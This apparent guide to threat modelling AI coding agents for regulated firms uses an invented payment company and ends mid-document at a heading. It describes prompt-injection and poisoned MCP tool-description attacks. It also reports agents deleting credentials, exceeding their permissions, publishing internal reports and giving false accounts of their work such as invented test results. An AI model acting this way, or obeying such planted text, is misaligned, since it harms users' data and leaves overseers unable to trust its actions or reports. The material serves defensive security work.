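# Threat modelling for AI coding agents in regulated environments: what to enumerate and how far published catalogues get a team

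## What coding agents, threat models and catalogues are

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes three generations of coding assistant: tools that completed a line of code as the programmer typed it (2020 to 2022), chat assistants (2022 to 2024) and, since 2024, agents that act on the codebase themselves. A person has to apply the text a chat assistant produces, whereas an agent makes the changes itself, usually with a developer's credentials. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need high privileges and a lot of freedom to do their work, so malicious code that gets in at this stage can spread far into production systems and sensitive data.

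Security teams in banks, payment firms, hospitals and government contractors have to work out what could go wrong with a coding agent and be able to prove to an auditor what it did. They record the possible problems in a threat model, a written account of what a particular system protects, what could go wrong with it and what the team does about each case. Many teams start from a catalogue, meaning any published list of risks, attack techniques, weaknesses, vulnerabilities or controls. How much a catalogue helps depends on what the agent does day to day.

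### One session, step by step

Penhallow is an invented company that processes card payments for online shops. A customer emails to say that a refund went through twice. A support clerk pastes the email into a ticket. A developer opens the folder that holds the refund service, starts a coding agent and asks it to fix the bug in the ticket.

The model receives more than that request. It runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, permissions, settings and memory. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in OpenAI's agent, Codex, builds one long text, the prompt. It contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command can touch), any further instructions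 from the user's settings and files, the current folder and, last, the developer's request.

Some of that text comes from the repository. Many projects keep an instruction file for agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with conventions like "run the tests before committing". The harness loads this file when a session starts, so anyone who can change it can change the text loaded into every later session. Gumbley and Ryan list these files among the places where an attacker can plant hostile text.

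In each pass of the loop, the model returns either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. Bolin notes that one turn could include hundreds of calls. At Penhallow, the agent fetches the ticket, searches for the refund code, reads a few files, runs the tests, reads the error, edits a function and runs the tests again. The customer's email is part of the prompt from the time the ticket is added to it.

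The ticket sits in another system, and the agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and it has become the de facto standard, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. The version dated 28 July 2026 shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools to call, data to read or ready-made prompts. Penhallow's ticket server might offer one tool that reads a ticket and another that posts a comment.

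MCP tools do not automatically inherit the harness's limits. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a harness can use the label to decide when to ask for confirmation. But Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these labels hints and warns that a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway.

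A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. Agent Skills documents an open format in which a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions, follows them and may run the bundled code. Penhallow could write a skill for changes to refund code. A developer could also download a skill from a stranger, and its instructions would enter the prompt in the same way.

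How much of this the developer sees depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which the developer must approve file edits and shell commands, and an auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode. The agent can run any command the developer can. The harness saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the developer can undo the edit. It saves no such copy for databases, outside services or deployments, so if the agent sends a real refund while testing its fix, rewinding the session does not reverse the refund.

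Finally, the agent commits its work and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

By this point the prompt holds text from the agent's supplier, the developer, the repository, the ticket server and a customer whom nobody at Penhallow has met. The customer's email could end with a line telling any automated assistant to copy the service's access keys into a comment on the ticket. That would be prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

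Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The comparison misleads people about the cure. Programmers stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why nothing equivalent exists for a language model. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and has no separate channel for commands.

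Harnesses label the parts of a prompt. Bolin lists four roles (system, developer, user and assistant) in decreasing order of priority, and suppliers train models to give some text more weight than other text. David C argues that this training, like markers around untrusted text and detectors that look for attacks, is an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one. These measures make attacks harder but do not guarantee protection, and an attacker can keep rephrasing. Some products advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

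Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT in 2023 to GitLab's Duo in 2025, in which researchers demonstrated data theft by prompt injection. He reports that the suppliers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left. After such a fix, the model can still follow instructions in hostile text, and when a company assembles its own mix of tools, no supplier can patch the combination.

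David C prefers to compare the model with a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully cure it. David C therefore advises constraining what the system can do with ordinary, non-AI safeguards, and choosing a different use if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. If Penhallow applied this rule strictly, an agent that had read the customer's email would have only the customer's rights and could not access the refund code. A working team will apply the rule less strictly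 and has to decide how much less.

### What makes an injection costly

An injected instruction does little damage if the agent has no private data to steal and no way to send data out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. His example is a GitHub MCP server that provided all three by itself. It could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private repositories, and open pull requests that leaked private data.

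More often the combination arises from several parts that each look harmless. The MCP maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a calendar event and used a calendar server together with a tool that runs code on the user's machine. They conclude that the risk depends on the whole session, since whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can call. Penhallow's session has the combination because it includes source code and keys, a stranger's email, and a shell that can send a web request.

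The three-part test covers only theft, but a payment company faces other threats. Maloyan and Namiot's list of attackers' aims includes planting malicious code, gaining privileges, disrupting work and securing lasting access, as well as stealing data. For example, an email could lead the agent to loosen the limit on refund amounts. This attack would need no outside channel, because the pull request would carry the change into production. Cutting the agent's network access would stop the leak of keys but not this attack.

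### Four questions and six letters

Teams use threat modelling to find such cases before an attacker does. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?" At Penhallow, the answer is the session described above: the ticket server, the repository, the shell, the credentials and the people who approve changes. Shostack avoids "What are we building?" because it suggests the team must analyse the whole system, including parts nobody is changing.

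The second question is "What can go wrong?", worded plainly so that both executives and engineers can answer it. The third is "What are we going to do about it?", and a team may reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The last is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, uses the wording "good enough" job instead. Shostack sees how that wording helps beginners, but objects that "good enough" is hard to define.

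To answer the first two questions, a team usually draws how data moves through the system and marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or control passes between parties that the team trusts to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises that data crossing a trust boundary may need to be validated or blocked. For a coding agent, Maloyan and Namiot mark boundaries between user and agent, agent and tool, one tool and another, and past and present sessions. Penhallow can draw a boundary between the customer's email and the developer's request, but the model has no reliable way to enforce it once both are in the prompt.

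STRIDE is a checklist for the question of what can go wrong. Its six letters stand for six categories of threat.

| Category | Meaning | A case at Penhallow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false claim of identity | The agent commits under the developer's name, and a reviewer takes the code for the developer's own |
| Tampering | An unauthorised change to data | Hostile text in a ticket leads the agent to raise the refund limit |
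| Repudiation | Someone acts and then denies it | The developer blames the agent for a change, and no record settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | A leak to someone without authority | The agent posts access keys in a ticket comment |
| Denial of service | A crash or overload | The agent reruns a failing test until the build servers stall |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | A customer's email triggers commands that run with the developer's credentials |

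A team takes each element of the diagram and asks whether any of the six applies. Microsoft recommends the method for beginners and warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will reveal. The lethal trifecta is easy to miss this way because the ticket server, the shell and the repository can each look acceptable when the team examines them separately.

### Five kinds of catalogue

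Nobody thinks of every threat unaided, and Microsoft tells teams to study published lists. These lists differ in what a single entry represents, so a team can answer different questions with each. The injected email at Penhallow would appear differently in each list.

| Kind of catalogue | One entry is | Example | The injected email in that form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | A broad kind of thing that can go wrong | The OWASP lists | Prompt injection |
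| Attack technique list | A method that attackers use | MITRE ATLAS | Planting instructions in content that a model will read |
| Weakness types | A type of flaw in software or hardware | CWE | A confused deputy |
| Product vulnerabilities | One flaw in a particular product | CVE | An entry only if a named product, such as the ticket server, has an identified flaw |
| Control list | A measure to put in place | The European standard ETSI TS 104 223 | Limits on the agent's tools, and logs of their use |

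CWE and CVE are the easiest to confuse. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a reference to one specific vulnerability, such as CVE-2025-32711, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. CWE is a list of flaw types that MITRE, an American non-profit, created in 2006 and still runs. It now has nearly 1,000 entries. A CWE entry can describe a flaw that nobody has yet found in any product, whereas a CVE entry exists only after someone finds the flaw and an authorised organisation numbers it. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, many of those organisations are the suppliers of the affected products. Nobody sells Penhallow's arrangement of ticket server, shell and developer credentials as a product, so a dangerous combination there can exist without any CVE entry.

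Counting entries is a poor way to compare catalogues. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew largely on OWASP and MITRE material to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They acknowledge that several of the threats overlap substantially and that the total partly reflects how finely they divided the subject.

### What "regulated" adds

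A regulated environment is an organisation whose software changes and data handling are subject to binding rules and outside audits. Like any company, Penhallow has to stop the bad refund, but it also has to show, perhaps a year later, who changed the refund code, on whose instruction, and who approved the change.

That gives repudiation more weight than it gets in most threat models. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a summary of Shostack's work, notes that a denial can be honest or false and that the key question for the designer is what evidence exists. An honest denial is quite likely with a coding agent, since the developer typed one sentence and the agent then took dozens of steps. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result, by default in a plain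 text file under the developer's home folder. The developer can ordinarily edit or delete that file, and so can a command that the agent runs with the developer's rights. Users can also change the setting for the commit line that credits the agent. If Penhallow wants a record that will satisfy an auditor, it has to keep a copy where neither the developer nor the agent can alter it.

Regulation can also turn an ordinary flow of data across a trust boundary into a breach. Microsoft gives the example of health data, which in some cases should not cross a boundary at all under the American law HIPAA. If an agent at Penhallow reads a log file containing card numbers, it sends them to the model's supplier as part of the prompt. The company may have to account for this even though no attacker was involved.

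## What to list: an inventory drawn from the agent's design

Penhallow's security team can begin its threat model with an inventory of its own system, before consulting a catalogue. The inventory lists the system's inputs, identities, reachable effects, approvals, records and suppliers. A published catalogue cannot supply details specific to Penhallow, such as the customer emails that clerks paste into tickets or the cloud key that somebody left in a developer's workspace last spring.

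Penhallow, the invented company, is European, holds card data and keeps its tickets in an issue tracker. Its agent runs commands in a container, which is an isolated workspace with its own files and programs. An outside provider hosts the model. One person has to approve each pull request, and the change then goes into production automatically.

### Drawing the system

The team can start from a published architecture. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of vibe coding, the practice of describing software in plain language and leaving much of the programming to an AI. Its architecture has six components: the interface where the developer types, the part that gathers context, the model, the tools, the environment where commands and tests run, and the environment where finished software is deployed. It also has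 five trust boundaries: between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tools, local machine and cloud, and agent and the outside ecosystem of packages and plugins. At Penhallow, the customer's email crosses from tool to agent when the ticket arrives, and from the local machine to the cloud when the harness sends the prompt to the provider.

The amount of authority to show for the agent depends on how developers use it. Jha and colleagues grade use from level 0 to level 5. At level 3 the agent runs commands while a developer supervises and approves risky steps. At level 4 the developer approves only the finished result, such as a pull request. A Penhallow developer may move between these levels in one day by changing the same product's permission mode. The researchers rate insecure generated code as getting no further than the repository at level 3, but they rate all 21 threats in their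 taxonomy as able to reach production at level 4. Penhallow should therefore show the most permissive arrangement its settings allow, even if most developers are more careful.

### Three questions for every row

For each item in the inventory, the team asks what an attacker could do, what the agent could do wrong without an attacker, and what Penhallow could not prove afterwards.

Accidents deserve as much time as attacks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 130 of them, the model did something that did not match what the user wanted. In 21, it followed instructions that an attacker had planted. These counts don't reliably show how often each happens, because people report the losses they notice and theft is easy to miss. But a team that listed only attacks would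 leave out many of these cases.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent products for such accidents, using 500 harmless tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials. They also deleted the rubbish, so an ordinary test of coding ability would have counted the task as done.

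Because it has auditors, Penhallow has to ask what it could prove, and the agent's own account will not help much. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent had reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

### List 1: content the agent reads

A model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, treats the two as one flow. The team therefore also has to write down who can add text to each source.

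Penhallow lists the customer's email in the ticket (row 1), the files in the repository (row 2) and the output of commands, including logs (row 3). The logs are easy to overlook because Penhallow's own software writes them. But a shopper could type an instruction into the "company name" field at checkout, the refund service could log it, and the agent could read it later while looking for a bug.

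Jha and colleagues point out that the text can do harm without containing an instruction, since the agent may copy a plausible but insecure code example throughout the codebase. They add that existing detectors cannot reliably tell an outdated example from one that an attacker planted. Penhallow might therefore find the flaw but never learn whether it was deliberate.

### List 2: instruction and settings files

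The AGENTS.md file (row 4) contains instructions for how the agent should work, but it doesn't enforce them. In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model failed to follow the user's instructions. In 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instructions from the prompt when it condensed a long session, so a better model would not have helped.

Settings files (row 5) have more force, because the harness applies them. Anthropic says that when a team commits Claude Code's project settings file, everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, plugins and hooks. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point in a session. Someone who can change that file can therefore run a command on colleagues' machines, and a reviewer who looks only at program code may approve the change without checking it.

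Several settings files can apply at once. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the organisation's managed settings highest, then command-line options, then the developer's local project settings. Anthropic's example of managed settings blocks certain file reads, disables the mode that bypasses permission checks and makes the harness ignore permission rules set by users and projects. Penhallow should record who can change each file and which files override it.

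### List 3: extensions

An extension's description alone can carry an attack. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an MCP tool that adds two numbers. In its description, they told the model to read a credentials file first and pass the contents along in an extra field called "sidenote", though the user had asked only for a sum. Some clients (the programs that connect a model to MCP servers) showed the extra field in their approval dialogs, but the user had to scroll sideways to see all of it.

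Penhallow has the issue-tracker server (row 6) and a skill for changing refund code, which includes a script (row 7). For each, the team notes the author, the version, what it can reach and whether its contents can change after approval. Gumbley and Ryan recommend vetting MCP servers and instruction files as carefully as software libraries. Accidents belong here too. For example, if the tracker has one comment field for staff and another that customers can see, the agent may pick the wrong one.

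### List 4: identities and credentials

An agent with a shell can use any credential it can find, whether or not anyone meant it to. Penhallow's developers gave the agent their repository login (row 8), and the MCP server holds a token for the issue tracker (row 9). Nobody gave the agent the cloud key (row 10), but a developer once saved it in the container to test something, so the agent can use it too.

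The team is trying to establish the agent's effective authority, which is everything it can make happen given its combined tools, credentials, network access and enforced limits. Penhallow never installed a "send refund" tool, but the agent can still send refunds if the cloud key unlocks the refund service and the container can reach that service. The team can track this excess authority like any other vulnerability.

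An agent may also ask for more authority than the job needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier stopped it.

OpenAI (2026) says it limits credential exposure when its own staff use Codex by keeping credentials in the operating system's secure store and tying every login to the company's workspace. Tying logins to the workspace also means that activity appears in logs the company controls.

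### List 5: effects the agent can cause

The team should list effects, because a list of forbidden commands is easy to get around. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent can delete a file with "rm", "unlink", a line of Python and many other methods. So Penhallow's row 11 reads "deletes or overwrites files", whatever the command. The row also covers files outside the project, because 42% of the harmful cases Zhong and colleagues analysed extended outside it.

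Each effect in the inventory has a note on whether anyone can undo it. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Penhallow can restore a committed file in seconds but can't reverse a live refund (row 12). The scale of each effect also matters. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

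A code change (row 13) can usually be reversed if somebody notices it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of how agents overstep a task, found unrequested changes to function bodies in up to 59% of coding cases, and checks on the finished task did not reveal them. That figure is the benchmark's worst result, so Penhallow should not treat it as typical, but it is a reason to compare every change with the original request.

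### List 6: data that leaves

Some data leaves every time the agent works, because each prompt goes to the model's provider (row 14) with whatever card numbers it contains.

Web requests from the container (row 15) are easier to control. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The team still cannot tell from a list of destinations what the agent will send to them. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Many developers use such sites daily, so a company might well have allowed it.

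### List 7: approval gates

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an independent check allows it. For each gate, the team should record who or what can approve the action, what the approver sees and how many requests they get.

The check on individual commands (row 16) is weak when a person does it. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It then paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. After 50 or more earlier prompts, the testers' rate fell to about 5%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Still, the drop over a session fits the user reports studied by Zhong and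 colleagues, in which constant prompting led people to approve everything. The prompts are also often uninformative. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

People look harder at larger decisions. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that Penhallow would do better to have people approve a few whole plans than dozens of single commands.

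A second gate controls the automatic build (row 17), which runs the tests on each pull request and often holds its own secrets. By default, GitHub requires a person to approve these runs for its Copilot agent. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove that step. If they do, the agent's code runs in the same environment as those secrets before anyone has read it.

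Penhallow's main gate is the single approval before deployment (row 18), so Penhallow needs to check what counts as an approval. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change cannot supply one, so a second person has to review it. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces an option, off by default, that counts an approval from Copilot's own reviewer toward the required number. A company with both features could believe that a person approves every change when AI has both written and approved some of them.

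### List 8: records

OpenAI observes that ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, but defenders must work out why. Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network requests that the harness allowed or denied. Penhallow needs this kind of detail in its session log (row 19), plus a link from each session to the history of commits, approvals and deployments (row 20). Binding rules on change control and logging determine how much Penhallow must keep and for how long.

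If prompts are logged, the log will contain any card numbers that the agent read, so Penhallow has to protect it as card data. The commit history sits in an ordinary folder that the agent can overwrite, so it needs a protected copy, as the session log does.

A complete log may still leave the cause of a fault unclear. Jha and colleagues found no existing mechanism that links the text a model read to the software a company later deployed. Penhallow could show that the agent had read forty files before it wrote a bad line, but not which of them led to it.

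### List 9: suppliers and updates

A supplier can change Penhallow's system without anyone at Penhallow doing anything. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so an automatic check replaced human approval for users who had not set another default. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the automatic check seems safer on average, but a company that had told its auditors that its developers approve each command would have needed to know about the change that day. Penhallow therefore lists the model and the harness (row 21), with their versions and the name of whoever reads the release notes.

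The agent also picks suppliers itself when it installs packages (row 22). Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and attackers can register the invented names. Jha and colleagues cite a study that measured average rates of at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Those figures predate the current models, but whatever the rate is now, someone has to decide whether the agent may install a package that no person chose.

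### The completed table

Another company can reuse the table by replacing the third column and answering the questions again. If the team cannot fill in a cell, it has found something to investigate.

| Row | List | What Penhallow has | What could an attacker do? | What could go wrong with no attacker? | What could Penhallow not prove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content | Customer email in a ticket | Tell the agent to post keys in a comment | The agent treats a complaint as an instruction | Whether the email caused the change |
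| 2 | Content | Code and documents in the repository | Plant an insecure example | The agent copies an outdated routine | Whether anyone planted the example |
| 3 | Content | Logs and test output | Type instructions into a checkout field | The agent acts on an old error | What the agent had read before it acted |
| 4 | Instructions | AGENTS.md | Add an order to skip a security check | The agent ignores or loses a rule | Which version the harness loaded |
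| 5 | Instructions | Project settings and hooks | Add a hook that runs on colleagues' machines | A broad rule lets a harmful command through | Which permissions applied that day |
| 6 | Extensions | Issue-tracker MCP server | Hide instructions in a tool description | The agent posts a staff note where customers can read it | Which description the model saw |
| 7 | Extensions | Refund skill with a script | Swap the script after approval | The agent uses the skill on the wrong service | Which script ran |
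| 8 | Identities | Developer's repository login | Push code in the developer's name | The agent deletes a shared branch | Whether the developer or the agent acted |
| 9 | Identities | Issue-tracker token | Read other customers' tickets | The agent reads more tickets than it needs | Whose request lay behind each read |
| 10 | Identities | Forgotten cloud key | Copy the key and use it elsewhere | The agent uses the key to get past an error | Who used the key |
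| 11 | Effects | Deleting or overwriting files | Destroy work or evidence | The agent deletes the only copy of a file | What the file contained |
| 12 | Effects | Sending live refunds | Send money to their own card | The agent sends a real refund during a test | Who authorised the payment |
| 13 | Effects | Changing code that will deploy | Raise the refund limit | The agent edits a function nobody mentioned | Why the line changed |
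| 14 | Data leaving | Prompts to the model's provider | Steal prompts from the provider | The agent sends card numbers from a log | Which card data left |
| 15 | Data leaving | Web requests from the container | Have source code sent to their site | The agent publishes an internal report | What each request contained |
| 16 | Gates | Check on each command | Hide a harmful step in a routine command | The developer approves out of habit | Whether the approver could see the effect |
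| 17 | Gates | Automatic build with secrets | Submit code that copies the secrets | A test contacts a live service | Whether anyone read the code before it ran |
| 18 | Gates | One approval before deployment | Mislead the reviewer with a false description | The reviewer misses a flaw in a long change | Whether a person read the change |
| 19 | Records | Session log | Have the agent erase it | The developer replaces the laptop and loses it | Whether the log is complete |
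| 20 | Records | Commit, approval and deployment history | Rewrite the commit history | The agent describes its change wrongly | Which prompt led to which deployment |
| 21 | Suppliers | Model and harness | Slip code into an update | An update changes a default setting | Which versions ran that day |
| 22 | Suppliers | Packages the agent installs | Register a name that models invent | The agent picks an abandoned package | Who chose the package |

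After writing the rows, the team can match them to catalogue entries, and the rows with no match will be as informative as the others.

### A published threat model of MCP

Huang and colleagues also applied STRIDE to all of MCP. They diagrammed how data moves among five components: the host program with its client, the language model, the MCP server, the outside data stores and tools, and the server that issues access tokens. They listed 57 threats across these components and assigned each to one of STRIDE's six categories. Tampering has 22 threats, information disclosure 16, denial of service 7, spoofing 6, elevation of privilege 5 and repudiation 1.

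They ranked the threats with DREAD, a Microsoft scheme that rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability up to 10 each and adds the ratings. Prompt injection scored the maximum of 50, and poisoned tool descriptions scored 46.5. The only repudiation threat, weak or missing logs, scored 15 (5 + 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 0).

That low score follows from the method. Three of the five ratings measure how easily an attacker can find, use and repeat a weakness, but a missing log can hurt a company under audit without anyone exploiting it. "Excessive agency", where a model makes unsafe decisions by itself, scored only 22.5 for similar reasons, although unwanted actions were the most common model failure in the reports Zhong and colleagues gathered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are subjective. A regulated team that borrowed the ranking unchanged would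 put its audit trail near the bottom.

The design influenced the list less than the diagram suggests. Huang and colleagues took many of the threats from earlier publications and then sorted them. For example, ten of the 13 threats to the model are OWASP's top ten risks for language models. A list assembled this way inherits the gaps in its sources. Similarly, Penhallow's table has 22 entries about proof mostly because the team asked 22 questions about it.

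Their experiment is useful for the extensions list. In November 2025 they tested four poisoned tools on seven clients. All four attacks succeeded against Cursor, while the other clients stopped some or most of them. These products have changed since, but the different results show that Penhallow cannot judge an MCP server separately from the harness that connects to it.

### A vendor's model of the development cycle

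SafeDep's *Threat Modeling the AI-Native SDLC* is organised by phase of the software development lifecycle (SDLC) rather than by component. It describes what changes in each of seven phases, from planning to monitoring, when an agent takes part. It then lists nine threats, most of them concerning packages, extensions and the build system.

This order reveals steps that a component diagram can hide, such as when an agent chooses a dependency. SafeDep describes a package name, "huggingface-cli", that models repeatedly invented. Researchers published an empty package under that name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months after Alibaba copied the invented command into a public document. SafeDep also rates missing audit trails as a high risk and mentions compliance failures in regulated industries, which fits Penhallow's situation better than a score of 15 out of 50.

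SafeDep sells security tools, and its article pairs each of the nine threats with one of SafeDep's own. The article omits threats that such tools do not address, like an unwanted live refund, and gives no method for its risk ratings. SafeDep warns that attackers could use logs and alerts to manipulate an agent that monitors production, but its table of risks by phase has no row for monitoring.

### What a drawing leaves out

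A team can only ask questions about the components in its diagram. According to OpenAI, Codex in the cloud has a setup phase that can use the network to install packages before the agent starts. Someone who drew only the agent, with its network access off, would miss that earlier connection and whatever came in through it. Memory is another common omission. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, marks one boundary between stored memory and a new session, and another between a public registry and the developer who installs something from it. Jha and colleagues draw neither boundary separately.

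*ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE with threats specific to AI and uses models to find threats directly from architecture diagrams. It can save a team hours of work once the diagram is drawn, but it cannot find a server that the diagram omits.

Going row by row can miss combinations, just as STRIDE can. Jha and colleagues describe attacks in which every step looks legitimate. At Penhallow, the agent might read a document with a flawed refund check (row 2), write the flaw into a change (row 13) and get it approved because the code looks ordinary (row 18). The team can look for such chains by tracing a path from each source of content to each effect. Three sources and three effects give nine paths, which the team can cover in one meeting.

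The drawing also goes out of date. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written their own rules for allowing shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Developers add MCP servers just as casually. OpenAI uses its Codex logs to see which tools and servers its staff use. Penhallow could do the same each month and add a row for any server that appears in the logs but not in the drawing.

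## What the published catalogues contain

Penhallow's team now has 22 rows and wants to compare them with the published catalogues, which are organised expert judgement. Practitioners and researchers propose threats they have seen or can imagine, argue over the wording and sometimes vote on the order. Nobody has a complete record of attacks on agents to derive a list from. A catalogue can show the team what has happened elsewhere, but what it contains depends on who contributed and what they had encountered.

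### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes short lists of security risks. It released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 and credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the work, say they released an early public draft, received thousands of comments and had a review board check the text. The board included members from Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute and NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology).

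Each entry describes a broad kind of risk and suggests mitigations. The middle column below gives the incident that Sotiropoulos and colleagues cited when announcing the list.

| Entry | Incident cited | What it means for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak | Text in a ticket replaces the developer's task with an attacker's |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Amazon Q | The agent uses a permitted tool to do damage, such as deleting the wrong folder |
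| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | None | The agent uses a forgotten key, or more of the developer's rights than the task needs |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit | An MCP server, skill or package brings in hostile code or text |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | AutoGPT | A request in plain language ends with the shell running a command that nobody intended |
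| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Gemini memory attack | An attacker's instruction stays in saved memory or AGENTS.md and reaches later sessions |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None | The agent trusts a forged message from another agent, such as an automated reviewer |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | None | One wrong change passes the automatic build, goes live and breaks other services |
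| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None | A confident summary persuades a reviewer to approve a harmful change |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Replit | The agent pursues something nobody asked for and conceals it |

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that none of the ten risks is theoretical, though their announcement names an incident for only six of them.

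The entries overlap. OWASP cites the GitHub MCP exploit under supply chain, but in Willison's account the attacker only had to file a public issue containing instructions, which would fit equally well under goal hijack. Penhallow should therefore expect one row of its inventory to match several entries, and it shouldn't count those matches as separate threats.

None of the ten titles concerns records, so Penhallow's last column, on what the company could not prove afterwards, has no obvious place in the list.

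### The longer list behind the ten

OWASP began publishing guidance on agents in February 2025 with a taxonomy called Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations. It later added a threat modelling guide and advice for developers. The ten risks condense this material. When OWASP released them, it also issued version 1.1 of the taxonomy, a minor update to keep the two consistent.

The longer document suits a team that is still looking for threats, because a top ten leaves out whatever its authors considered less pressing. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's work on how agents fail refers to the longer document, and that products from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to it or build it in. Microsoft's list would therefore not give Penhallow a fully independent second opinion, because it draws partly on OWASP's work.

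### The 2026 list for language model applications

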